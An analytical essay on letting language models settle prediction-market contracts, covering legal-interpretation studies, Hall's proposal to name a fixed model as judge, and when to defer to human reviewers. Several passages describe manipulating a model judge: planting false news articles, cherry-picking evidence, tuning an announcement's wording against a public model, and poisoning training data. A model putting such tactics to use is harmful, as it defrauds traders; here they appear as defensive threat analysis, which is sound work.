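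Purushothama and colleagues also describe Eric Martínez's study, which used real court cases about ordinary meaning. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that the figures are similar to their own but think a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time. Both positions are reasonable, because Martínez compares models with courts, while Purushothama and colleagues ask whether a model is reliable enough to use at all.

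In Petersen and colleagues' follow-up, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still did not match people's judgments well. A resolver built on such a model might give traders the same unexpected reading every time.

In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams treated variation between runs as useful evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 whether buses, bicycles, skateboards and other things are "vehicles", the term in Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the spread of replies with a survey of more than 2,800 people. When people disagree about whether a word applies, the model's replies should ideally vary too, and a single reply can't show that variation.

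Critics on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, object that Engel and McAdams found their prompt by trial and error and that even the best one matched the survey poorly. They also point out that the study covered only one word. A prompt chosen because it fits a known survey may not work for a word such as "suit", where a resolver would have no survey to check it against.

### Three models and one rulebook

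The closest parallel to resolving a contract comes from AI companies' rules for their models. OpenAI publishes a long model specification that describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full document to three models from different companies and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses were "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". The researchers counted the last two together as problems.

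Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Those shares make it possible to correct each pair's agreement for chance:

| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 0.34 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 76.8% | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for all three models together, which counts as moderate agreement. They checked examples of the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules and few from oversights. Unlike in Kota's test, the models did not need to search for evidence, because each had the complete rule and response.

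The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice. The models would probably agree more often on everyday responses. But disputed contracts are also unusual cases. If a market's result depends on which company's model the platform chose, that is much the same problem as having it depend on which judge hears the dispute.

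### Whether models follow the letter

People often expect software to apply a rule literally. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran found some support for this in *Judge AI* (2025), which repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case, in which the experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

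Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, even when prompted to behave more like the judges. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment also followed precedent, so this strictness is not unique to machines.

Traders might prefer the model's approach because they don't want a resolver to favour the more likeable side. But a judge can set aside sympathy for a defendant and still consider what a rule was meant to achieve. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o would have resolved the Myrnohrad market, where the rule's wording pointed to a map but its purpose was to track who actually held the town.

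Zhang and colleagues describe three disagreements that are more useful here. In the first, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's rules call for factual accuracy. The o3 model found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude found one on the grounds that deliberately leaving out established science defeated the aim of accuracy.

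In the second case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and received a simplified teaching example. This time o3 found a violation because it read the rule on financial advice as requiring a disclaimer, which the response lacked. Claude accepted the response as educational. In both cases, o3 kept closer to the wording of the rules, and Claude gave more weight to their purpose.

The third request was to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the responding model refused. This time Claude was the one relying on a specific provision. It judged the refusal a violation because the rules contain an explicit exception for transforming text that users supply. Gemini accepted the refusal under a broader principle that allows a model to push back when a request goes against the user's interests.

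The three examples show that one model can favour purpose in one case and wording in another, but they are too few to establish how often each model reads literally. Zhang and colleagues also found that no model was consistently strict or lenient. Even a trader who knew that Claude would be the resolver could not safely predict which approach it would take.

### Contracts with a missing term

In ambiguous cases it is hard to know whether a consistent reading is also correct. Arbel and Hoffman created cases with known answers for their 2026 paper, *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had agreed to, described a dispute that the clause would decide, and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options.

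The main test used three contracts: a rapper's booking agreement, a law firm's fee agreement and a supply contract for plastic bottles. The readers were 465 laypeople, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models run 20 times each. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Laypeople averaged 55% correct, lawyers 59% and the models 88%.

The researchers then hid one clause in each of 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all of them filed in 2025 or 2026. The six models identified the right outcome 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 of the contracts. This is strong evidence that recent models can infer a good deal from the rest of an agreement and often reach the same answer.

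Some of that success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. Given only the titles of the three original contracts, the models still got 68% right. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the normal commercial or legal rule, but 60% when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into those two groups, so the last two figures are approximate.

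In the bottle contract case, the models agreed on a wrong answer. A drinks company had told its supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered the first question, whether the company had to pay. The second question was what price the supplier could charge. The models got this wrong in all 84 of those runs, and in 81 they chose the same option, the price listed in the contract's first section, so more runs or more models would only have made the mistake look more certain.

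In the paper, the researchers also tested rewording by asking models about a set of recent agreements twice, once whether one party should win and once whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the rest, the models contradicted themselves, for example by saying that each side should win. Changing only the party named in the question was enough to cause these contradictions, without any of the double negatives in Purushothama and colleagues' wordings.

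These results apply less directly to gaps in a prediction market's rules. The hidden clauses recorded decisions the parties had already made, whereas a gap concerns a situation nobody considered. Arbel and Hoffman say their test reveals little about cases where the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. They argue that such true gaps are rarer than scholars suppose and that the rest of a contract is still evidence of what the parties would have wanted. But a typical Polymarket question has only a few sentences, written by the platform, so a model has much less to infer from than it would in a supply contract with many negotiated terms that bear on one another.

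### How consistent people are

Human readers are less reliable than critics of models sometimes imply. The appeals judges in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases disagreed despite having full briefs. In the contract test, 45% of laypeople's answers were wrong, even though the hidden clause gave a definite answer.

In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson found that both laypeople and judges overestimated how many others would interpret a contract as they did. A human resolver who finds a criterion clear may therefore be facing a borderline case without realising it. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges could use models to correct this kind of overconfidence.

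No available study gave people and models the same disputes repeatedly and in several wordings, so their consistency can't be compared directly. People would remember their earlier answers, so a fair test would have to leave weeks between attempts or give each wording to a different group.

### What a well-argued answer proves

Models can produce legal explanations that experts like. In Salinas, Frieders and colleagues' *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), 16 American contracts professors and two Google systems answered the same 40 questions, of the kind students ask in office hours. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

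The models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. They did almost as well on hypothetical cases, which require applying law to facts, as on questions about settled rules. The professors marked only 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the models' lead.

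The professors were choosing the answer they would rather give a student, not deciding which side should win a case. Salinas and colleagues say that two opposing answers can both be excellent. When two or more professors compared the same pair of answers to a hypothetical, they made the same choice about 65% of the time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test shows why good arguments can be weak evidence for a ruling. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides of a case, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the competing arguments differently. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The models found that the limit met this vague standard in some runs but not in others.

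How much an argument proves depends on how easily the model could have argued for the wrong side. Suppose a reviewer gives a ruling a 60% chance of being right before reading the reasons. The model writes a convincing argument for 95% of its correct rulings and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing argument, the reviewer should put the chance at:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 61%

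If the model could write a convincing argument for only 30% of its wrong rulings, the chance would rise to 83%. Clear cases are more like this, because arguing for a wrong ruling usually requires misquoting a rule or leaving out a fact, which a careful reader can spot. In a borderline case, both sides have good arguments, so a convincing argument shows that the ruling is defensible but is weak evidence that the opposite ruling would have been worse.

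## The argument for naming a model as judge in advance

Traders can know before they bet who will make a borderline ruling and how, even if good reasons cannot prove that the ruling was right. In an essay that a16z crypto published in January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed having a language model make these rulings.

Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises startups and blockchain protocols. The firm invests in the field he writes about, and Gensyn (2026), a company that uses AI models to settle its prediction markets, lists a16z's crypto arm among its backers. Hall's essay carries a disclaimer that its views are not a16z's. His connections are a reason to look for evidence from other people, though they don't make his argument wrong.

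### How the proposal works

A contract's creator would write the resolution criterion as usual, and would also name the exact model version, its prompt and the sources it may consult. A blockchain would record these choices so that nobody could quietly change them. Traders could inspect them before deciding whether to take part. After the event, the named model would run with the recorded prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid.

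Hall thinks a resolver should resist manipulation, get most rulings right, show traders in advance how it will decide, and look neutral to both sides. He thinks human committees struggle most with manipulation and neutrality, in cryptocurrency and elsewhere. He also cites credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Committees of large financial firms vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have accused them of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistency.

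His case for a model depends on four claims:

- The model has no stake in the result.
- Nobody can change the rule once trading starts.
- Corrupting the model's ruling costs more than bribing a voter or editing a web page.
- The model only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its faults.

### A judge with no stake

UMA's token holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal compared blockchain records with Polymarket data and linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. The true numbers may be higher, since the newspaper could count only accounts it could trace. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes, so a few people with bets could decide a result.

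These figures show an opportunity for abuse but not how often anyone took it. The newspaper did not report how many results would have changed without the conflicted votes. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. Token holders also share a reason to rule honestly, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting UMA.

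One voter, "Scout", defended betting on the disputes he helped to decide. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, which cast 8% of votes in recent disputes and votes for holders who pool their tokens. It dismissed him in April over alleged market manipulation, which he denies. He argued that voters without a bet spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while those with one do the research. If he is right, a token vote must rely on biased or careless judges. A model avoids this problem because it will read as many documents as its operator pays for, regardless of who wins. This seems a solid point in Hall's favour.

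The findings are stronger evidence against token voting than for models. Kalshi already takes responsibility for disputes itself, and Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, told the newspaper that Polymarket should do the same.

Naming a model also leaves people with interests of their own in charge of several steps. Gensyn's platform Delphi, the closest working version of Hall's proposal, is an example. It opened to the public on 22 April 2026 after a test period that began the previous December. Anyone can create a market on Delphi and earn revenue from it. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, the creator picks the judge from a curated list, which includes a fast commercial model and an open-source one that others can re-run.

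The open-source option is more work for the creator, who collects the data from the named sources by hand, adds it to the prompt and runs the model. The creator then selects the outcome that the model's response indicates, as Gensyn's *Settling a Market* explains. The software produces a receipt that lets anyone repeat the calculation. FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets* points out that the receipt shows the model ran correctly on its inputs, but not that the inputs were true. If the creator miscopied a rainfall figure from a weather site, the receipt would confirm a wrong answer.

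Traders can check a rainfall figure against the site, but a selection of news articles is harder to check because a creator can favour one side by leaving out a report without misquoting anything. Suppose a borderline case comes out "yes" for one in five reasonable selections. A creator who privately tries five selections has a 67% chance of getting at least one "yes" (1 − 0.8⁵), if the results are independent. A platform could prevent this by having a fixed program gather the evidence and by publishing every run.

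The model's developer may also have a stake in the outcome. In Kalshi's market on the top AI model of April 2026, for example, a model from any leading developer would have been judging its maker's product or a competitor's.

### A rule that cannot change midway

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court in July 2026 over the contract on Strategy's bitcoin. They argue that Polymarket changed the question after the event by posting a note that confirmation also had to come before the deadline. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they also say that the company controlled the result despite the UMA vote, because it wrote the rules, posted the clarification, kept trading open and accepted the outcome.

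Their claims include breach of contract and false advertising. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant's *Traders sue Polymarket CEO Coplan over Strategy market decision* appeared. Cryptoast's *Pourquoi près de 1 900 traders portent-ils plainte contre Polymarket ?* describes a class action by 1,869 traders over an estimated $6.5 million, but The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) mentions only two plaintiffs. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

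Hall's proposal would have removed the main complaint, because it would have limited the model to the original prompt, which did not include the later note. Wood and Bush might still have lost, because locking the prompt would not have resolved the ambiguity in the original rule, and the model would have had to choose a reading of it.

A lock also rules out useful clarifications, such as an announcement before the NATO summit on whether Zelenskyy's black jacket would count as a suit. A contract could allow clarifications until a stated date, but they could hurt people who had already traded.

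Naming a model in advance is even less secure if the model runs on its developer's computers. Hall would identify the model by a dated version, but the developer can withdraw that version. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, about 16 months after releasing it. If a contract on the 2028 US presidential election had named that model in early 2025, its judge would have been retired three years before the vote. A long contract therefore needs either a named successor or an open-weight model, which anyone can store and run. With either option, the search engine and the web pages that the model will consult can still change.

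Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, which appeared about a week after Hall's essay, raised a different objection. A trader who loses could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite answer, because tiny rounding differences can change an output. There would then be no definitive answer to check the ruling against. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that nobody can guarantee an identical re-run of the commercial models on Delphi, so traders have to trust the model and the market's creator.

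One solution is to remove the variation. EigenAI, which sells this service, claims identical outputs in all 10,000 of its own test runs. Everyone who runs or checks the model must use the same type of chip, and special software fixes the order of the chip's calculations. Anyone can challenge a published result, and independent verifiers then repeat the calculation. If the results differ, whoever published the false one loses a deposit.

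A close ruling is just as arbitrary when the model repeats it every time. Setting the temperature to zero, for example, gives traders the same answer on every run but doesn't show them how close the model came to giving the opposite one.

A cheaper approach, which also works with commercial models, is to fix the number of runs in advance and take the majority answer. If each run has a 90% chance of returning "yes", the majority of 21 independent runs will almost certainly be "yes". If the chance is 60%, the majority will be "yes" about 83% of the time. The loser of a close case could still hope for a different result from another 21 runs, but everyone could see from the count that it was close.

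### The cost of corrupting a ruling

Hall argues that an attacker would have to tamper with the model's sources or plant material in its training data long beforehand. The second route looks difficult because, if someone writes a contract after the model has finished training, the attacker would have needed to guess the question in advance.

Sources are easier to tamper with than a fixed model. One unapproved edit to a map was enough to decide how the Myrnohrad market resolved, and a model would have ruled the same way if the contract had told it to follow the map. Fixing the model doesn't protect a contract that relies on a single page from edits to that page.

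Traders can sometimes change the event they are betting on. Polymarket offered five-minute Bitcoin contracts that depended on the price at a single instant. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about two months of these contracts and found unusually large orders on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the last seconds before settlement, followed by sudden price reversals. According to Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine*, 821 accounts gained $8.2 million in the periods that the researchers classed as probably manipulated. Small investors bore 93% of the losses, excluding those of professional market makers. The study did not prove intent, or that the people who placed the orders also held the winning contracts.

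*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that this kind of manipulation does not require compromising the oracle. The recorded price was real, so even a flawless judge would have paid the winners. Polymarket changed the criterion instead of the resolver. It now uses the average price over 30 seconds for five-minute contracts and over 60 seconds for 15-minute and four-hour contracts. An attacker has to hold the price up or down for longer, which costs more. A much longer average would give better protection but include price movements after the moment traders were betting on.

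A market's own prices are an especially poor source. *SoK* considers a rule that would finalise a result once its contracts had traded above 99 cents for long enough, and warns that holders of losing contracts could trade among themselves to trigger it. A model that treats the market price as evidence could be manipulated in a similar but milder way.

Hall recommends using several independent sources. This would have helped with the map, but sources can conflict, as they did over Venezuela's election. The contract therefore also has to rank them or specify how many must agree. The list is also public from the start, so an attacker has as much time to study it as the traders do.

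The potential reward for misleading a model also grows with the number of contracts that name it. Bribing UMA voters affects one dispute at a time, whereas a method of misleading a popular model might work on hundreds of contracts. Hall wants platforms to settle on a few well-tested combinations of model and prompt so that traders can compare contracts easily, but this would make each combination a more valuable target.

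### Whether being predictable is enough

Hall says that a model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". If it tends to rule a certain way in ambiguous cases, experienced traders will take that into account. But prices will then reflect a mixture of the event's probability and traders' beliefs about how the model will rule, and early in the same essay Hall complains that poor resolution has this effect.

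How much harm a model's errors do depends on the kind of error. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model misses one in five real events but never reports a false one. A "yes" contract that pays $1 is then worth 24 cents (0.30 × 0.80), and reading that price as a probability gives an estimate six points too low. Someone who knew the error rate could divide by 0.8 to recover the 30%, but hardly anyone could do this today because accuracy varies so much by subject.

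A vague word causes a different problem. Imagine that before the NATO summit traders had given Zelenskyy a 20% chance of wearing a traditional suit, a 30% chance of wearing something in between and a 50% chance of wearing something that was clearly not a suit. The price would have depended on what they knew about the model:

| What traders know about the model | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| It counts an in-between outfit as a suit | 50 cents |
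| It does not count an in-between outfit | 20 cents |
| Nothing, so they treat both readings as equally likely | 35 cents |

The prices of 50 and 20 cents are each a forecast for one clear question about his clothes, although a newspaper reader who sees only the word "suit" cannot tell which question. The price of 35 cents is partly a forecast of his clothes and partly a guess about the model. So Hall is right that predictability improves a price, but only for people who know which reading the model will adopt. The easiest way to tell them is to write that reading into the criterion, and then nobody needs to predict how the model would have read it.

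Astral Codex Ten explains that traders have coined the word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality of the criterion. Naming a predictable model as judge would protect traders who had tested it beforehand, but not those who had only read the contract.

Anyone could run such tests, because the model and prompt would be public. They could describe a possible event, see how the model rules, change a detail and try again. They would need many trials, since small changes in wording can reverse an answer. A trading firm could afford thousands, while an ordinary trader would probably run none. Professionals already get a similar advantage from studying the small print, and many people would consider it fair.

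Naming a model in advance is harder to defend when the person testing it can also influence the event. Suppose a contract depends on whether a company "announces a partnership", and someone who has bet on the outcome is drafting the press release. They could test different phrasings until the model gave the ruling they wanted, without changing what the company had agreed to do. They could also try to predict how a human resolver would rule, but they could not privately test hundreds of phrasings on that person.

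Keeping the prompt secret until the event would prevent this but sacrifice the transparency that Hall wants. A platform could instead publish a list of several models and draw one at random afterwards. Nobody could then tailor a statement to a single judge, but traders would also find the ruling harder to predict, because models often interpret the same rule differently.

### What Hall leaves to people

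Hall concedes that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply a criterion inconsistently, and that attackers could plant stories in smaller news outlets. He wants platforms to begin with low-stakes contracts, build a record of which models and prompts work best, and show traders the whole arrangement before they bet.

People would still decide which models to trust, when to update the standard choices and what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. He wants to move them from ruling on individual cases to setting general rules.

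Correcting obviously wrong answers doesn't fit that aim, because someone has to decide that an answer is wrong while money depends on it. If nobody can overrule the model, an obvious mistake pays the wrong side, but if somebody can, traders again face the discretionary decisions that the lock was supposed to end. Hall does not say how he would resolve this. Allowing corrections only for errors that anyone can verify, such as a misread figure, would keep most of what he promises.

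### Results since January 2026

Nobody appears to have published how often Delphi's models rule correctly or how often traders object. Gensyn's launch announcement mentions "millions in test volume", which measures trading. Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to have given a model the final decision. The accuracy tests by Kota and others used questions with known answers, so nobody had bet on the model's ruling or had a reason to mislead it. To test Hall's argument, a platform would have to let a named model settle real contracts, publish every ruling and have independent readers check a sample.

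Hall's next study, Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, was about writing rules rather than applying them. He and his colleagues collected 10,000 sets of rules from Kalshi and Polymarket. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score a large sample of them for ten possible flaws, then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the scores. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, this model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The researchers separated out disputes that UMA had dismissed as premature, so the result is better evidence about wording than a count of all disputes would be.

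The flaws that best predicted a dispute were a vaguely defined question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and the lack of an identified source. Contracts in the riskiest grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those in the safest. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may already have had information about some of the disputes, and that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for.

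### Which criteria suit a named model

Hall's argument works best for contracts whose wording settles the answer and whose outcome several independent sources report, such as contracts on who wins a match or an election whose result nobody disputes. Traders can then expect the model to give the right answer, so the price still tracks the event. The model also avoids the conflicts of interest and days of delay of a token vote. If the answer is a number in a database, a data feed is more reliable.

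The argument is narrower when the contract uses a vague word or does not rank its sources. Naming the model in advance can still be fair to the traders, because they accept the same judge before they know whom it will favour. That may be enough for two friends with a small bet. It is less satisfactory for a market whose prices journalists and officials quote as probabilities, because each price will partly reflect traders' forecasts of how the model will interpret the contract.

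The argument is weakest where one web page decides the result, where someone with a bet can choose the wording of the announcement the model will read, or where the contract may outlast the model. It also fails when the rules have a gap or when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. The person who locked the prompt did not foresee those situations, so the traders never agreed on an answer, only to let the model pick one.

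## How to tell which cases a model should hand over

A platform can let a model decide some of its contracts and pass the rest to a human reviewer, provided it can tell which ones to pass on before anyone knows the right answers. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system may decline a case, and evaluators measure its accuracy on the cases it keeps. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 rule for machines that recognise printed characters. Under that rule, the machine declines whenever no character reaches a set probability.

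Declining cases raises accuracy only if the system would have got them wrong more often than the rest. Kota tested this on his 1,189 Kalshi questions. He scored each question by the average confidence his three models stated, plus one point if all three gave the same answer. He then measured accuracy on the highest-scoring questions, gradually including lower-scoring ones.

| Coverage | Correct among the questions kept |
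|---|---|
| 50% | 97.47% |
| 75% | 90.12% |
| 100% | 82.93% |

These cumulative figures imply that the models were right on about 75% of the questions between half and three-quarters coverage, and on only 61% of the final quarter. A platform deciding whether to extend its coverage should look at the models' accuracy on the cases it would add, because average accuracy stays respectable long after accuracy on the added cases has become poor.

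Developers can also train a model to decline cases on its own, instead of comparing a score with a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better choices about when to decline. A separate threshold also suits a market because traders can read it before they bet.

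### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model rules correctly and h the chance that the human does. Let L be the loss from a wrong ruling and c the cost of a review. The expected cost of each option is:

Model decides: (1 − p) × L

Human decides: (1 − h) × L + c

The model should keep the case when its expected cost is no higher than the human's, which simplifies to:

p ≥ h − c/L

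Kota cites a similar rule from Mozannar and Sontag, who studied when a program should defer to an expert. Under their rule, the program hands over a case whenever the expert is more likely to be right. The two rules are the same when review is free.

Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and costs $50 per case. If a wrong ruling would do $200 of harm, the fee is 25% of the harm, so the model should decide whenever its chance of being right is at least 70% (95% minus 25%). If a wrong ruling would do $100,000 of harm, the fee is only 0.05% of the harm, and the threshold rises to 94.95%. A model with a 90% chance of being right should therefore decide the $200 case and hand over the $100,000 one.

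The threshold never rises above h, however large the stake. If reviewers are right 80% of the time on some type of question and the model is right 85% of the time, the model should keep those questions even when millions of dollars depend on them. A large stake justifies paying for a better resolver, but it doesn't make reviewers more accurate than the model. The estimate of h must also come from the cases that reviewers would actually receive. Those are harder than average, so a reviewer's record on routine questions will probably overstate h.

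The loss L is hard to measure. A wrong ruling moves money from one group of traders to another, so the harm is the unfairness and the damage to trust in the market. The payout on open contracts is a convenient starting point for estimating L. Delay costs little, because locking up money for five days at 5% annual interest costs about 0.07% of it.

### Stated confidence

The cost rule requires a value of p for each case. The easiest source is the confidence score that a model gives with its ruling, but these scores have been unreliable in several tests.

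In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. It matched people's choices 72% of the time. Its stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by 21.5 percentage points on average, and was usually too high. The confidence scores also barely separated correct judgments from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect judgment, the correct one had the higher confidence about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

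A newer model did no better in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026). In August 2026, Lail had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 for dice with no description and 0.4 for dice with a weak hint, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both groups. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

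### Agreement between models

Kota found confidence more useful when he averaged it over three models and combined it with whether they agreed. He split the questions at the median confidence, 0.91. The error counts are calculated from his percentages.

| Answers | Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
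| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

The models split on 211 questions, and the majority was right on only about 58% of them, whether confidence was high or low. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to hand over a case. But a platform that reviewed only the splits would miss the 114 unanimous errors, which were 56% of all errors. If it also reviewed the unanimous answers with low confidence, it would miss 12 errors.

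On some subjects, models often agree on a wrong answer. The three models disagreed on 10 of the 50 questions about companies, but the majority answer was wrong on 21, so at least 11 of the wrong answers were unanimous. A poor record on a subject is therefore a reason for human review even when the models agree.

If the platform kept only the 563 unanimous, confident answers, it would send 626 questions, or 53%, to people. The models got 551 of the kept questions right, so the accuracy of the whole system would be:

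(551 + 626h) / 1,189

The system's accuracy would be about 96% if reviewers are right 95% of the time and 88% if they are right 80% of the time, compared with 83% for the models alone. The models' majority was already right on 435 of the 626 questions (69%), so reviewers who did worse than that would lower the system's accuracy. Kota did not test people on these questions, so their actual accuracy, h, is unknown.

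The cost rule also gives the smallest loss that justifies a review in each group, c/(h − p), as a multiple of what the review costs:

| Group | If reviewers are right 95% of the time | If reviewers are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | Never | Never |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 5.1 times the cost | 21.8 times the cost |
| Split | 2.7 times the cost | 4.5 times the cost |

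If a review costs $50 and the weaker reviewers do it, a split vote is worth reviewing once a wrong ruling would do about $225 of harm. For a hesitant unanimous answer, the threshold is about $1,090. Even the better reviewers would introduce more mistakes than they fixed if they reviewed the confident unanimous answers.

The 97.87% figure calls for some caution because Kota set the cutoff at 0.91, the median confidence on the same questions he used to measure accuracy. Using the median distorts the result less than picking the best of many cutoffs would, so the bias may be small, but 0.91 has no special meaning for other models or prompts. His 1,189 questions also came from only 703 markets, 486 of which supplied two questions each. A model often gets both questions from a market right or both wrong, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

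The table also provides little evidence about ambiguous rules, because Kota drew his questions from KalshiBench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduced that set, describes the questions' detailed criteria as "ensuring unambiguous ground truth".

Checking whether models agree might also help expose manipulation. Kota suggests that if someone planted a false article that swayed two models but not the third, the split vote would send the case to a person. But his three models are given the same documents, so a better forgery could sway all three and make the false ruling look safe.

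### Repeated runs

Running one model several times is simpler than maintaining three. If its ruling changes between runs, the case probably deserves review. Identical rulings are much weaker evidence that the model can keep the case, because a model can repeat the same mistake nearly every time, as several models did with the price in Arbel and Hoffman's bottle contract.

Changing the wording of the prompt may reveal more about which cases are ambiguous than repeating the same prompt. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people classify texts from political science studies. They found that repeated runs of one model can point to ambiguous texts, but not equally well everywhere. Small changes to the prompt also altered most models' answers significantly more often on texts the three people had disagreed about.

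This works only if the model is stable on clear cases. In Purushothama and colleagues' insurance test, some of the older models changed their rulings with the wording in almost every dispute. A platform using one of them would have to send nearly every case to a human reviewer.

### A challenge from one of the parties

A trader who loses under a model's ruling may have information that none of the models had. For example, asking Kota's models again about Glen Powell and *Saturday Night Live* would not have helped, but a trader who held "yes" and had watched the show could have objected. Kota based his plan for passing cases to people partly on UMA's oracle, which already relies on such challenges.

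How much a challenge proves depends on what the challenger stands to gain. Under Polymarket's usual bonds, a successful challenger gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Suppose that overturning the ruling would also earn the trader X dollars on their contracts, and that they put the chance of success at q. Treating the challenge as final, for simplicity, it is worth making when:

q × (X + 375) > (1 − q) × 750

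or, rearranged:

q > 750 / (X + 1,125)

| Gain on the trader's contracts if the ruling changes | Chance of success that justifies a challenge |
|---|---|
| $100 | 61% |
| $1,000 | 35% |
| $10,000 | 7% |
| $100,000 | 0.7% |

A trader with $100,000 at stake therefore has reason to challenge a ruling that is almost certainly correct, while one with $100 at stake may accept a ruling that is quite likely wrong. This makes a challenge weak evidence of an error in a large market, and the lack of one weak evidence of accuracy in a small market. The incentives are still useful because they produce most challenges where L is large and a review costs little by comparison.

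Challenges don't reliably identify ambiguity either. UMA says most of its disputes are about answers submitted too early, and a resolver can usually settle those by checking a date. A platform could filter out such cases first and send its reviewers only the disputes over meaning.

To object, traders also need to know what the model based its answer on. If the platform publishes only "no", a trader can't tell whether the model missed a document or read the rule differently. Listing the sources and the model's reading of the rule would let the trader point to the mistake. The platform can't skip the objection stage by forecasting disputes from the rules, because the models that Wen and colleagues tested missed most disputes.

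### Calibrating a threshold

A platform that keeps confident rulings has to decide how much confidence is enough. Jung and colleagues developed a way to set the threshold so that the rulings above it agree with people at a chosen rate:

1. Collect cases that people have already judged. The main tests used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
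3. Calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the number of cases.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the last threshold before that upper limit exceeds the rate you are willing to accept.

Suppose a platform will accept 10% disagreement and wants to be 90% certain of staying below it. If 100 cases clear the threshold, the threshold passes if the model disagrees with people on five of them but fails if it disagrees on six, even though 94% agreement is above the target. A model whose true disagreement rate was 10% would produce six or fewer disagreements about 12% of the time, which is more than the 10% chance of error the platform allowed.

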